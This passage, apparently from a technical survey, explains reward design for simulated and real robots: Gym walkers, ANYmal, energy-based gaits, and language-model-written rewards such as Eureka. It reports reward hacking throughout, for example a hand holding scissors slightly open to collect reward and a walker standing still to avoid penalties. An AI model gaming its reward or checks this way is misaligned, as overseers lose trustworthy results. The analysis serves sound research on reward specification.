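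Each task needs only one human demonstration. Training episodes start at points along the demonstrated path, as some of the Lego arm's attempts started partway through a successful run. An episode stops if the object strays too far. The policies learned in simulation to turn a screwdriver and use a pair of scissors, then did both on two real hands without further training. The main difficulty was again the gap between the simulator and the hardware, because small errors in the simulated friction or shape can make a finger lose its grip.

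## Walking robots and rewards with a dozen terms

A robot hand that turns a block has a target to reach, but a walking robot usually has only a speed to keep up. The simplest reward for walking is therefore the forward speed itself. Most of the simulated walkers in OpenAI's Gym used some version of

r = (forward speed) + (bonus for not having fallen) − w_a·‖a‖²

This is the standard recipe with speed in place of distance, and a bonus for staying up in place of a bonus for arriving.

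### Speed, survival and effort

The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged body with six motors, has the simplest reward. According to *GEP-PG* (2018), the reward is the forward speed minus 0.1·‖a‖², where a is the vector of motor actions, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the body falls, so there is no survival bonus. Actions range from −1 to 1, so running all six motors at full torque lowers the reward by 0.6 per step, as much as losing 0.6 m/s of speed. Any violent movement that adds more than 0.6 m/s therefore raises the reward.

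For other Gym robots, including the one-legged hopper and the humanoid, the episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot gets a constant bonus for every step before that, as in cart-pole. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that a humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps gets 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Suppose the reward also includes about 1 per step for each m/s of forward speed. A humanoid that lurches forward at 1 m/s and falls after 100 steps gets about 600, while one that walks at that speed for the whole episode gets about 6,000. Walking is the best policy, but a learner that stands still has to go through many attempts that get only a few hundred before it can walk. The paper's random search did find controllers that stood still for all 1,000 steps. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the bonus during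 training.

Removing the bonus can also make results worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with TD3, one of the algorithms that Freitag and colleagues later used, and set the bonus to 0, 1 or 5. It tested all the policies without the bonus to make the scores comparable. A bonus of 1 did much better than the others. At 0 the walker had trouble discovering even a basic gait, and at 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the other terms. The two studies used different learners and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an engineer can't copy the right bonus from one to the other.

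Besides standing still, simulated robots can learn other poor behaviors. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes walkers that dive forward slowly, a local optimum that comes from penalizing both effort and falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that Gym's swimmer could learn to curl up and flail. Its learning curve rose as if training had worked, and only the video showed that it wasn't swimming.

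Even successful policies could move strangely. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes running the random search on the humanoid with many random seeds and getting "rather peculiar gaits". It concludes that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning reasonable ways to walk. Such gaits are likely because the formula has no term for posture, smoothness or how hard the feet hit the floor, so any gait that is fast and stays up scores well.

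### A simple reward on difficult ground

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) kept the reward short and varied the terrain instead. They thought hand-tuned walking rewards were brittle because the learner overfits. A peculiar gait can score as well as a sound one on an endless flat track, but it fails more often on varied ground, which widens the gap in reward between the two.

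"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" (2017) trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses that a program generated afresh for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, walls to walk around, ramps, and platforms to jump onto or duck under. The main reward was for forward speed, with a small penalty on torque. The researchers also took a few terms specific to each body from earlier work and did not tune them. The flat walker lost reward if its torso left a set range of heights and angles, the four-legged body and the humanoid lost reward for straying from the middle of the track, and the humanoid got a bonus for not falling.

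The walker reliably learned, across training runs, to jump gaps, crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself. No reward term was given for jumping or crouching. The walker learned faster on courses that started easy and got harder.

Heess and colleagues worked only in simulation, where motors can't overheat and hard landings cause no damage. Training on varied ground discourages gaits that trip, but it does little to discourage gaits that shake the legs violently and still clear the hurdles.

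### ANYmal and the cost of real motors

According to *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a legged robot trained in simulation on forward speed alone often learns to flail its limbs or slam its feet down, because the simulator models these movements inaccurately. Real motors can't reproduce them, and trying could damage the robot.

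Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg and has 12 motorised joints, to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Their formula has two terms for the task and six for the manner of walking:

| Term | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 10 | Standing, drifting |
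| Matching the commanded turning rate | 6 | Veering |
| Torque, squared | 0.005 | Straining the motors |
| Joint speed, squared | 0.03 | Flailing |
| Height error of a moving foot, relative to 7 cm | 0.1 | Scuffing the ground |
| Sideways speed of a foot on the ground | 2.0 | Slipping |
| Tilt of the body | 0.4 | Leaning |
| Change in torque since the last step, squared | 0.5 | Jerking and shaking |

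The program multiplies each weight by the length of the time step, so the reward totals don't depend on how often the controller acts. If the robot falls or a joint reaches its limit, the episode ends with a penalty of 1.

The two task terms use a bounded curve,

1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the size of the error. It equals 0.25 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so perfect tracking of the turning rate gives 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. (With the signs as printed, this would come out as a cost, which must be a slip.) Hwangbo and colleagues first considered the plain size of the error as a penalty. An untrained robot makes large errors, so it would do better by falling over at once and ending the penalties, like the cart-pole that loses 1 per step. With the bounded curve, a bad step gives almost nothing, but it never gives less than falling.

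### Phasing in the penalties

Hwangbo and colleagues describe the trade-off in the other six terms. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were low, but it stood still when they were high, because standing avoids nearly all of the penalties.

They solved this by starting with weak penalties. The program multiplied the six terms by a factor k, which began at 0.3 and changed after every round of training:

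k ← k^0.997

Each round raised the penalty factor, a number between 0 and 1, to a power slightly below 1, which brought it slightly closer to 1. The factor was 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The task terms kept their full weight throughout, so the robot learned to walk before it learned to walk gently. The factor has to start low enough that the robot doesn't stand still, which an engineer can check by watching the first hundred rounds. Freitag and colleagues' reward curriculum uses the same logic but switches the penalty on all at once.

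On the real robot, the policy followed random commands with an average speed error of 0.143 m/s, against 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller, and it used less torque and power. A second policy, trained on faster commands, reached 1.5 m/s and beat ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s. These results depended not only on the reward but also on a neural network that Hwangbo and colleagues trained on measurements from the real motors to simulate how they respond. Policies trained with simpler motor models fell before completing a single step.

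Someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to design and tune the walking reward. Conventional controllers for such robots take months. A third skill, getting up after a fall, took about a week and needed eleven reward terms. Hwangbo and colleagues say that standing up was as easy to learn as the other tasks, but making it safe took longer. Hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts are hard to write as a formula, so they had to adjust the reward several times. The robot then got up from all nine positions they tried, including one that was almost upside down.

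### One step of a trot

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics processor, and ANYmal learned in under 20 minutes to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Earlier controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. An engineer can now change a reward, retrain and see the result within an hour.

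Their reward has nine terms. The tracking terms use e^(−error²/0.25), which is also a bounded curve. The table shows the reward calculation for one step, with the robot commanded to go straight ahead at 1 m/s. The measurements are made up but plausible for a trot in which each leg swings twice a second.

| Term | What it discourages | Weight | This step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | Standing, drifting | 1 | 0.2 m/s too slow | +0.852 |
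| Matching the turning rate | Veering | 0.5 | Off by 0.1 rad/s | +0.480 |
| Vertical speed, squared | Bouncing | 4 | 0.1 m/s | −0.040 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | Wobbling | 0.05 | Squares add up to 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Torques, squared | Straining the motors | 0.00002 | 10 Nm at each of 12 joints | −0.024 |
| Change in joint commands, squared | Vibrating | 0.25 | 0.1 radian at each joint | −0.030 |
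| Collisions | Hitting knees and shins | 0.001 | None | 0 |
| Each foot's time in the air, minus 0.5 s | Shuffling | 2 | No foot lands | 0 |
| Joint accelerations and speeds, squared | Flailing | 0.001 | Squares add up to 9,000 | −9 |

The first eight rows add up to 1.21. The policy acts 50 times a second and the program multiplies every term by the time step of 0.02 seconds, so the robot would get a reward of about 0.024 per step.

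The penalty in the last row outweighs this. If eight of the joints swing 0.3 radian (17°) either way twice a second, their squared accelerations add up to about 9,000 on average, and the trot scores −7.8. A robot standing still scores about 0.49, almost all of it for correctly not turning. With these weights, the best policy is to ignore the command and stand still.

Rudin and colleagues' robots did walk, so they almost certainly trained with a smaller acceleration weight than the one in their table. Escontrela and colleagues, who used this reward for comparison, give the acceleration penalty a weight of 0.00000025, four thousand times smaller. The penalty is then about 0.002, and the trot scores 1.21 again. Standing scores higher than this trot once the weight rises above roughly 0.00007. Escontrela and colleagues also give collisions a weight of 1. At 0.001, a robot could bang its knees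 on every stair with almost no penalty. Anyone who copied the formula from the printed table would probably get a robot that stood still, and might blame the learning algorithm.

The air-time term discourages short steps. Suppose the program applies it whenever a foot lands. A trotting robot whose feet spend 0.25 seconds in the air then loses (0.5 − 0.25) × 2 = 0.5 per landing, which averages 0.08 per time step. If the robot shuffles instead, with steps a fifth as long and five times as frequent, each foot spends 0.05 seconds in the air and the robot loses 0.9 per landing. With 40 landings a second, the average loss is 0.72 per time step, more than half of the trot's tracking reward. Without the term, the two gaits would score about the same, because shuffling would raise the acceleration penalty by only about 0.05 and could save as much by reducing bounce and wobble.

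The tracking curve is wide enough that a robot can get most of the reward at low speeds by standing still. With a command of 0.3 m/s, a stationary robot gets e^(−0.36) = 0.70 for speed and 0.5 for not turning, or 1.20 of the possible 1.50. Walking perfectly adds only 0.30, and the trot's penalties, including those for landings, come to 0.20. Doubling all the penalties to get a smoother gait would bring them to 0.40 for the same trot, more than walking adds, so the robot could learn to ignore slow commands.

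Rudin and colleagues didn't prescribe a gait, and the robot always learned to trot. But it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low, and they had to adjust the reward weights before they could run the policy on the real ANYmal. The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For the A1, which weighs a quarter as much as ANYmal, they reduced the torque penalty. Cassie, a two-legged robot, didn't learn to walk until they added a term that rewarded standing on one foot.

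### Replacing the penalties with energy

Most of the penalties in these formulas discourage some form of wasted effort. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with a single penalty on energy use. Animals go from a walk to a trot to a gallop as they speed up, and biologists had found that each gait uses the least energy in its own range of speeds.

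The reward for the A1 had three parts:

r = [−20·|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)²] − 0.04·P + 20·v\*

Here v is the forward speed, v\* is the target speed and P is the mechanical power, each motor's torque times its joint speed, summed over the 12 motors. The last term is a survival bonus.

Fu and colleagues set the survival bonus to 20·v\*, where v\* is the target speed. This cancels the speed penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot scores zero at any target speed. Every 0.1 m/s of forward speed adds 2, so a robot that trots at the target of 0.9 m/s scores 18 minus the energy penalty. If the trot uses about 41 joules per metre, as they measured in simulation, its power is 37 watts and the penalty is 1.5. The energy weight would have to be about 12 times larger for standing still to score as well.

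The straight-line speed term also gives a stationary robot a clearer signal than a bounded curve does. When the commanded speed is 1 m/s, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds only 0.02 of a possible 1 under the reward of Rudin and colleagues. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided a penalty of this kind because a robot could end it by falling, but here the bonus cancels the penalty for standing still, so falling gains nothing.

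Even so, the robot learned to stand still first, by about round 500 of 15,000, and then began to move. It learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, to trot at 0.9 m/s and to bounce, a gait close to a gallop, at 1.5 m/s. Fu and colleagues compared the energy per metre in simulation with that of a conventional controller that follows a preset gait and computes the forces at the feet:

| Gait | Energy reward | Conventional controller |
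|---|---|---|
| Walk, 0.375 m/s | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Trot, 0.9 m/s | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| Bounce, 1.5 m/s | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The conventional controller did not minimize energy use when swinging its legs, so it was not a strong baseline on this measure. On the real robot, the policies produced the same three gaits.

Fu and colleagues also tracked five penalties that other researchers use, on torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size. All five fell during training, though none was in the reward. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

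The formula is short partly because other parts of the set-up replace the missing terms. An episode ended if the body dropped below 28 cm, rolled more than 0.4 radians or pitched more than 0.2 radians, so the robot had to keep its body roughly level even without a reward for it. The policy could move each joint only a limited distance from its standing position. The simulated ground was slightly bumpy, which forced the robot to lift its feet. On flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Rough ground, which Heess and colleagues had used to teach jumping, replaced a reward term for foot height here.

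A single policy for all speeds was harder to train, and when trained directly it learned only the walk and the trot. Fu and colleagues first trained a separate policy at each of the three speeds, then had the single policy copy them early in its training. They say engineers can add penalties for hard impacts to protect the robot on very rough ground.

### A style score from 4.5 seconds of dog

Escontrela and colleagues replaced the hand-written penalties with a score that a program learns from recordings. They took 4.5 seconds of motion-capture data of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and converted the dog's movements to the proportions of the A1 robot.

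A neural network called the *discriminator* receives two successive states, the joint angles and speeds at one moment and the next, and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot. If D is its output, the style reward is

1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²

with a minimum of 0. A movement that the discriminator takes for the dog's gets 1, one that it can't place (D = 0) gets 0.75, and one that it recognises as the robot's gets 0. The policy and the discriminator train together, as in the apprenticeship learning for the helicopter, but with a neural network in place of a weighted sum of features.

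The full reward is 0.35 times a task reward for following speed and turning commands plus 0.65 times the style reward. Escontrela and colleagues compared it with the task reward alone and with the reward of Rudin and colleagues, which in their version has 13 terms for style. They measured each policy's *cost of transport*, the power it uses divided by its weight and speed, in simulation:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
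|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost, 13 hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost, style learned from the dog | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Speed reached, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Speed reached, 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

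The policy with no style terms was trained only to follow commands, and it followed them more accurately than the others. It did this by vibrating its legs against the ground, which the researchers considered too violent for a real robot. The policy with a learned style used 21% to 32% less energy than the one with hand-written style terms. It ran slightly slower than commanded, while the policy with hand-written terms ran slightly faster.

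The hand-written reward might have done better with different weights. Rudin and colleagues had designed it for ANYmal and lowered the torque penalty when they moved to the A1. Escontrela and colleagues don't report searching for better weights, and they did not compare their method with an energy penalty. Fu and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that copying recorded motion gives gaits that look realistic but aren't necessarily efficient for a particular robot, whose motors and mass differ from an animal's. The dog data did produce an efficient gait on the A1, though, and the robot switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, as dogs do.

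The learned score may also keep the robot from learning to stand still. None of the clips shows a motionless dog, so the discriminator could easily distinguish a motionless robot from the clips and would give it little style reward.

*Motion tracking* also uses recordings, but it rewards the robot for matching the recorded pose at each moment, like the rewards for following a pilot's flight path or a person's hand. Escontrela and colleagues say that tracking has reproduced many dynamic skills in simulation, but that it keeps the policy close to each clip and needs extra software to choose between clips when the set is large and varied. Their discriminator doesn't compare the robot with any particular moment in the recordings. Their robot could take sharp turns and follow commands at speeds absent from the 4.5 seconds of recordings.

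Both uses of recordings suit humanoids, whose style of movement is especially hard to write as reward terms. Jeon and colleagues' simulated humanoid ran with its legs turned inwards until they added posture terms, and Cassie needed its extra term to walk at all. Escontrela and colleagues report that the discriminator method, which began in computer animation, lets animated characters do complex tasks while still moving like people. The engineer no longer has to define a natural stance, but still writes the task reward and chooses how much weight to give style relative to it.

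### Letting a program set the weights

Penalties that grow during training are still in use. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a legged robot to walk and handle objects by placing its feet on chosen contact points. Its main reward doesn't favour any gait and has four terms, including one for correct contacts, a bonus when all the contacts are correct, and one for stepping close to the centre of the target. Penalty weights start at 0 and grow with the difficulty level, which rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5. Since the reward for contacts could encourage the robot to rush, higher levels add a penalty if a foot moves faster than 1.75 m/s while walking or 0.5 m/s while handling an object.

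This schedule depends on how well the robot is doing, while Hwangbo and colleagues' schedule depends only on how long the robot has trained. In both, an engineer decides in advance how the weights will change. In *Reward Training Wheels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a second learner adjust the weights instead. They tested it on wheeled robots, whose rewards have fewer terms than those of legged robots.

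The robot, which they call the student, trains on a main reward for reaching its goal plus several auxiliary terms. The teacher is another policy:

1. It looks at the recent history of the weights, the student's main reward and the student's score on each auxiliary term.
2. It picks a new weight between 0 and 1 for every auxiliary term.
3. The student trains for a while on the resulting reward.
4. The teacher gets the student's main reward as its own reward, and the cycle repeats.

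The teacher can drop an auxiliary term once it no longer helps the student reach the goal. For example, a collision penalty may help a robot learn to avoid obstacles early in training but later keep it farther from them than necessary.

In one task, a robot had to drive through narrow corridors. It got 20 for reaching the target, and the auxiliary terms were −2 for a collision, +2 for progress and +1 for keeping a safe distance. In the other, a vehicle had to cross steep, uneven ground. These are the success rates in simulation, in percent:

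| Method | Corridors | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed by an expert | 80.3 | 34.4 |
| Weights changed at random | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| Conventional planner, no learning | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| Weights set by the teacher | 82.7 | 76.7 |

In the corridors, the gain over the expert's weights is about as large as the variation between runs. On rough ground the gain is large, but the expert's weights did worse there than a planner that doesn't learn, so the expert may have chosen them badly. Random weights did worst, so changing the weights doesn't help by itself. Wang and colleagues claim that their method does best on every measure, but in their simulations the vehicle tilted slightly more than it did with the expert's weights. In a test on physical robots, the teacher's policy succeeded in all five trials, and the expert's succeeded in two of five.

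The teacher can only scale terms that someone has already written, so it can't add one for a behaviour that nobody anticipated. Because the weight is at most 1, the penalty for a collision never exceeds the 2 that the engineer assigned.

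## Benchmark suites and rewards written by language models

A person had to write every reward term that Wang and colleagues' teacher adjusted. Since 2023, language models have increasingly written the terms too, mostly for *benchmark suites*, collections of simulated tasks that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. These tasks usually come with a hand-written reward, so researchers can compare the generated rewards with an expert's.

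### Fifty tasks from one template

Meta-World, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues released in 2019, has 50 tasks for a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer and inserting a peg. The suite tests whether one policy can learn many tasks, and whether practice on some tasks speeds up learning a new one. The designers wrote a dense reward for each task and gave the rewards a common structure. The 2019 reward for picking up an object and placing it was roughly

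r = −‖h − o‖ + c₁·min(o_z, z)·[hand at the object] + c₂·e^(−‖o − g‖²/c₃)·[object at height z]

Here h, o and g are the positions of the hand, the object and the goal, o_z is the object's height, and z is its target height. The three terms reward reaching, lifting and placing, and each of the last two applies only after the arm has completed the previous stage. Tasks that need no grasp leave out the lifting term. The Lego arm's reward had the same stages.

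The designers later rewrote the rewards, largely because their sizes differed so much between tasks. An algorithm learning a single task can handle almost any reward scale, but a network that estimates returns for many tasks at once has trouble when the scales differ. Suppose the maximum reward per step is 1,000 in one task and 10 in another. At those maximums, an estimate that is 10% off is wrong by 100 in the first task and by 1 in the second. Training usually minimises the squared error, so the error in the first task counts 10,000 times as much. The newer rewards run from 0 to 10 per step in every task.

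In 2025, Reginald McLean and colleagues re-examined the suite in *Meta-World+*. They found many undocumented changes, including the change of rewards, and found papers that compared scores across versions. The same algorithm performed differently under the two sets of rewards, so a gap between two papers' scores could come from the rewards instead of the algorithms. Their release lets users choose the reward version and reproduce the older results.

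### Eureka

A benchmark task comes with a simulator and a measure of success, which is everything a program needs to run the loop of writing a reward, training, checking and changing it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the loop with the language model GPT-4:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
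2. Ask for 16 reward functions, each of which must report its terms separately.
3. Train a policy under each one that runs, and score the policies by the task metric.
4. Keep the reward whose policy scored best, and record the values of its terms at several points in training.
5. Show GPT-4 this record along with the score, and ask for 16 improved versions. Stop after five rounds.

The program repeats the whole search five times, so it tries up to 400 rewards for each task. This is feasible because the Isaac Gym simulator runs thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

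The record in step 4 gives GPT-4 information that a success rate can't. If a term stays at the same value throughout training, the robot isn't learning anything from it. If one term is a hundred times larger than the rest, it probably outweighs them. GPT-4 responded as an engineer would, by changing weights, rewriting a term in another form or adding new terms. When Ma and colleagues showed it only the score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Asking for 32 rewards at once also produced worse results than two rounds of 16.

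The Eureka paper compared rewards generated by a language model with rewards that researchers had written for 29 tasks. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from cart-pole to walking robots and hands. The other 20 used two simulated Shadow hands for tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other. Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average gain of 52%.

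The 83% appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 out of 29. For the Isaac Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues measured the gain on a scale where a policy trained directly on the task metric scores 0 and one trained on the human reward scores 1. If those two policies score 4 and 5 on the metric itself, a policy that scores 6 gets a 2 on the scale, which is a gain of 100% even though the metric rose by only 20%.

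Ma and colleagues also trained a Shadow hand to spin a pen, which they say nobody had done before, even in simulation. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random target orientations, using a reward written by Eureka. They then trained it further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, and it spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy nor one trained from scratch on the spinning reward could complete a single cycle. Like the success-only reward for the Lego arm, the generated reward therefore worked only with a good starting point.

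### How good were the experts' rewards?

The generated rewards are still in closed form, since they are short programs that compute a number from the simulator's measurements. They outperformed the human rewards on many of these tasks, so those tasks were not too complex for a formula.

Eureka's results don't show that the experts could not have found the generated reward formulas. Eureka tested up to 400 rewards per task and chose among them by the same metric used to compare them with the human rewards, while the experts may have stopped once their reward worked. However, Ma and colleagues trained every policy with settings that other researchers had tuned for the human rewards, which may have put the generated ones at a disadvantage. They report no human-written reward for pen spinning, so that result doesn't show that writing one by hand was infeasible.

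Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human reward as its first draft on several two-handed tasks. The result beat both the human reward and Eureka working alone, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a formula. This is plausible, because choosing the quantities mostly takes common sense, while the right weights and shapes depend on how the learning algorithm behaves.

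A test with less experienced people suggests that at least one of the experts' rewards was easy to beat. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) asked twelve graduate students with varying experience to write a reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. The task is one of the nine from Isaac Gym, and its official reward has many carefully tuned terms. The students had a short time to write a reward, train, watch the video and revise. With ordinary training, five of their rewards scored between 1.49 and 1.62, where the official reward scores 1.

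The other seven scored between 0 and 0.66. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A third, which scored 0.30, resembled the official reward but gave the action penalty a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. The scores vary so much that a single expert's formula is weak evidence of what people can achieve.

### Making a bad reward less harmful

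Lee, Hong and Agrawal ran this test to evaluate a training method, HEPO, which makes better use of whatever reward the engineer has written. HEPO trains two policies side by side. One learns from the hand-written reward h alone. The other learns from

(1 + α)·r + h

where r is the task reward, such as 1 for success, and α is a weight that the program adjusts. If the second policy does worse at the task than the first, α goes up and success counts for more. If it does better, α goes down. The aim is a policy that follows the hand-written reward as long as this doesn't make it worse at the task than the policy that follows nothing else. Each policy collects half of the data and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no extra practice.

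They tested HEPO on the same two suites that Ma and colleagues used, also 29 tasks. The table gives the average of the middle half of the runs, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the policy trained on the hand-written reward scores about 1:

| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus hand-written reward, fixed weight | 0.84 |
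| Hand-written reward only | 0.98 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but a learner can still be slow to find that policy. The poor result that Lee, Hong and Agrawal report is therefore weak evidence for their claim that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. They used the hand-written reward as the potential. A good potential estimates the value of a state, and a formula made of effort penalties and bonuses isn't designed to do that. Jeon and colleagues had better results with potentials made from posture terms, which they added to a reward that their humanoid could already learn from.

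HEPO scored higher than ordinary training on nine of the students' twelve rewards. The average score over the middle half of runs rose from 0.44 to 0.94, so with HEPO the hastily written rewards did about as well as the official one. The score for the reward with the weak action penalty rose from 0.30 to 1.68.

The remaining three scored 0 with both methods, including the two with the wrong sign. In those cases the policy that follows only the hand-written reward never opens the cabinet, so the other policy can match it by also failing, which gives no signal for changing the weight α. HEPO can correct a badly balanced reward only if that reward leads to success at least sometimes.

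### How often generated rewards fail

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted the failures among rewards that language models wrote for the 20 two-handed tasks. They looked at Eureka and at URDP, a later method that tunes the numbers in each reward more efficiently:

| | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learned nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The policy earned high reward but failed the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

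In the first group, both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero throughout training. Yang and colleagues give the example of lifting a pot with two hands, where the model had added a seemingly relevant term for the pot's upward speed. Speed fluctuates during contact, so the term gave the learner a noisy signal.

The second group is reward hacking. In a task where the hands had to open a pair of scissors, the model wrote a reward term for how far open the scissors were. The hands held them slightly open and received that reward at every step, much as the Lego arm received its grasp reward by holding on to the brick.

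Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which gives the language model a map of which quantities affect success, and they don't report the same rates for that method. Their figures for Eureka also come from running it on a different language model from the original GPT-4.

Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards failed, but this matters less because each round produces 16 of them. If 32% of rewards failed independently, all 16 would fail about once in a hundred million rounds, though in practice the failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks. Eureka also discards hacked rewards, because it ranks rewards by success at the task, and a policy that holds the scissors slightly open doesn't succeed. This works only if the measure of success is sound.

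### Judging the behaviour from video

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Eureka's rewards often led robots to complete tasks in unintended ways, such as a humanoid throwing a package to a target instead of pushing it. The throw counts as a success, so Eureka's feedback doesn't mark it as wrong.

The Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model to split an instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind a package and placing both hands on it, and to write reward functions with a term for each subtask. After training, the model uses videos of every policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1, and it explains each score. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model revises the subtasks and the code.

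In one round the robot pushed the package to the goal by leaning its torso against it. The model gave the subtask for hand contact 0.5 and rewrote the reward to multiply the term for moving the package by the contact value of whichever hand touched it less. With contact values of 0.5 for the left hand and 0 for the right, the robot now gets nothing for moving the package, however fast the package goes. The Control Suite's swing-up reward multiplies its factors for a similar reason.

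Lee, Subramanian and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks from a suite called ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. *Alignment* is how well the behaviour matches the instruction, as another model, GPT-4.1, rated it from video, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Tabletop, alignment | Tabletop, success | Humanoid, alignment | Humanoid, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
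| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(The paper's chart has these figures for the human dense rewards on the humanoid tasks, while its text gives 0.25 and 0.08.)

On the tabletop tasks, watching the video made little difference, except that only the Reward Design Agent solved the hardest one, plugging in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent had much higher alignment than Eureka but somewhat lower success. Some drop in success is expected, because a robot that must push a package with both hands has fewer ways to succeed than one that may throw it.

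The alignment scores probably favour the Reward Design Agent, because it spent five rounds adjusting to feedback from one video-watching model and was then scored by another. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the videos. They also wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks themselves, because HumanoidBench doesn't include any.

Some problems with the rewards remained even with video. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from trying to throw it. The Lego arm's grasp reward had similarly discouraged stacking.

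### Comparing the methods with one another

By 2026, Eureka had many variations, each tested on different tasks with a different language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published methods in one program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and nearly every search trained 40 policies.

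The six methods performed similarly. The researchers then switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped. These were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model or keeping the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training. Adding five simple choices to the Reward Design Agent made it perform significantly better.

They also measured the distance between the generated rewards and the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward that ships with a task. This distance is unaffected by potential-based shaping, and a distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. On ten Meta-World tasks, the generated rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, while random rewards were 0.65 away. But further rounds didn't bring the generated rewards closer, and closeness to the reference didn't predict a higher score.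 Ma and colleagues had likewise found that Eureka's best rewards often correlated only weakly with the human-written ones.

Most later rounds only changed weights, which may explain why the gains shrank from one round to the next. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, it made no difference whether a search made all 16 attempts in one round or spread them over several. Feedback helped on three of the harder tasks.

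### Hopping and rocking on HumanoidBench

The researchers then checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task and how natural it looked. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The table shows the correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark's own scores. A correlation of 1 means that both ranked the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

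| Suite | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym (simple walkers and others) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
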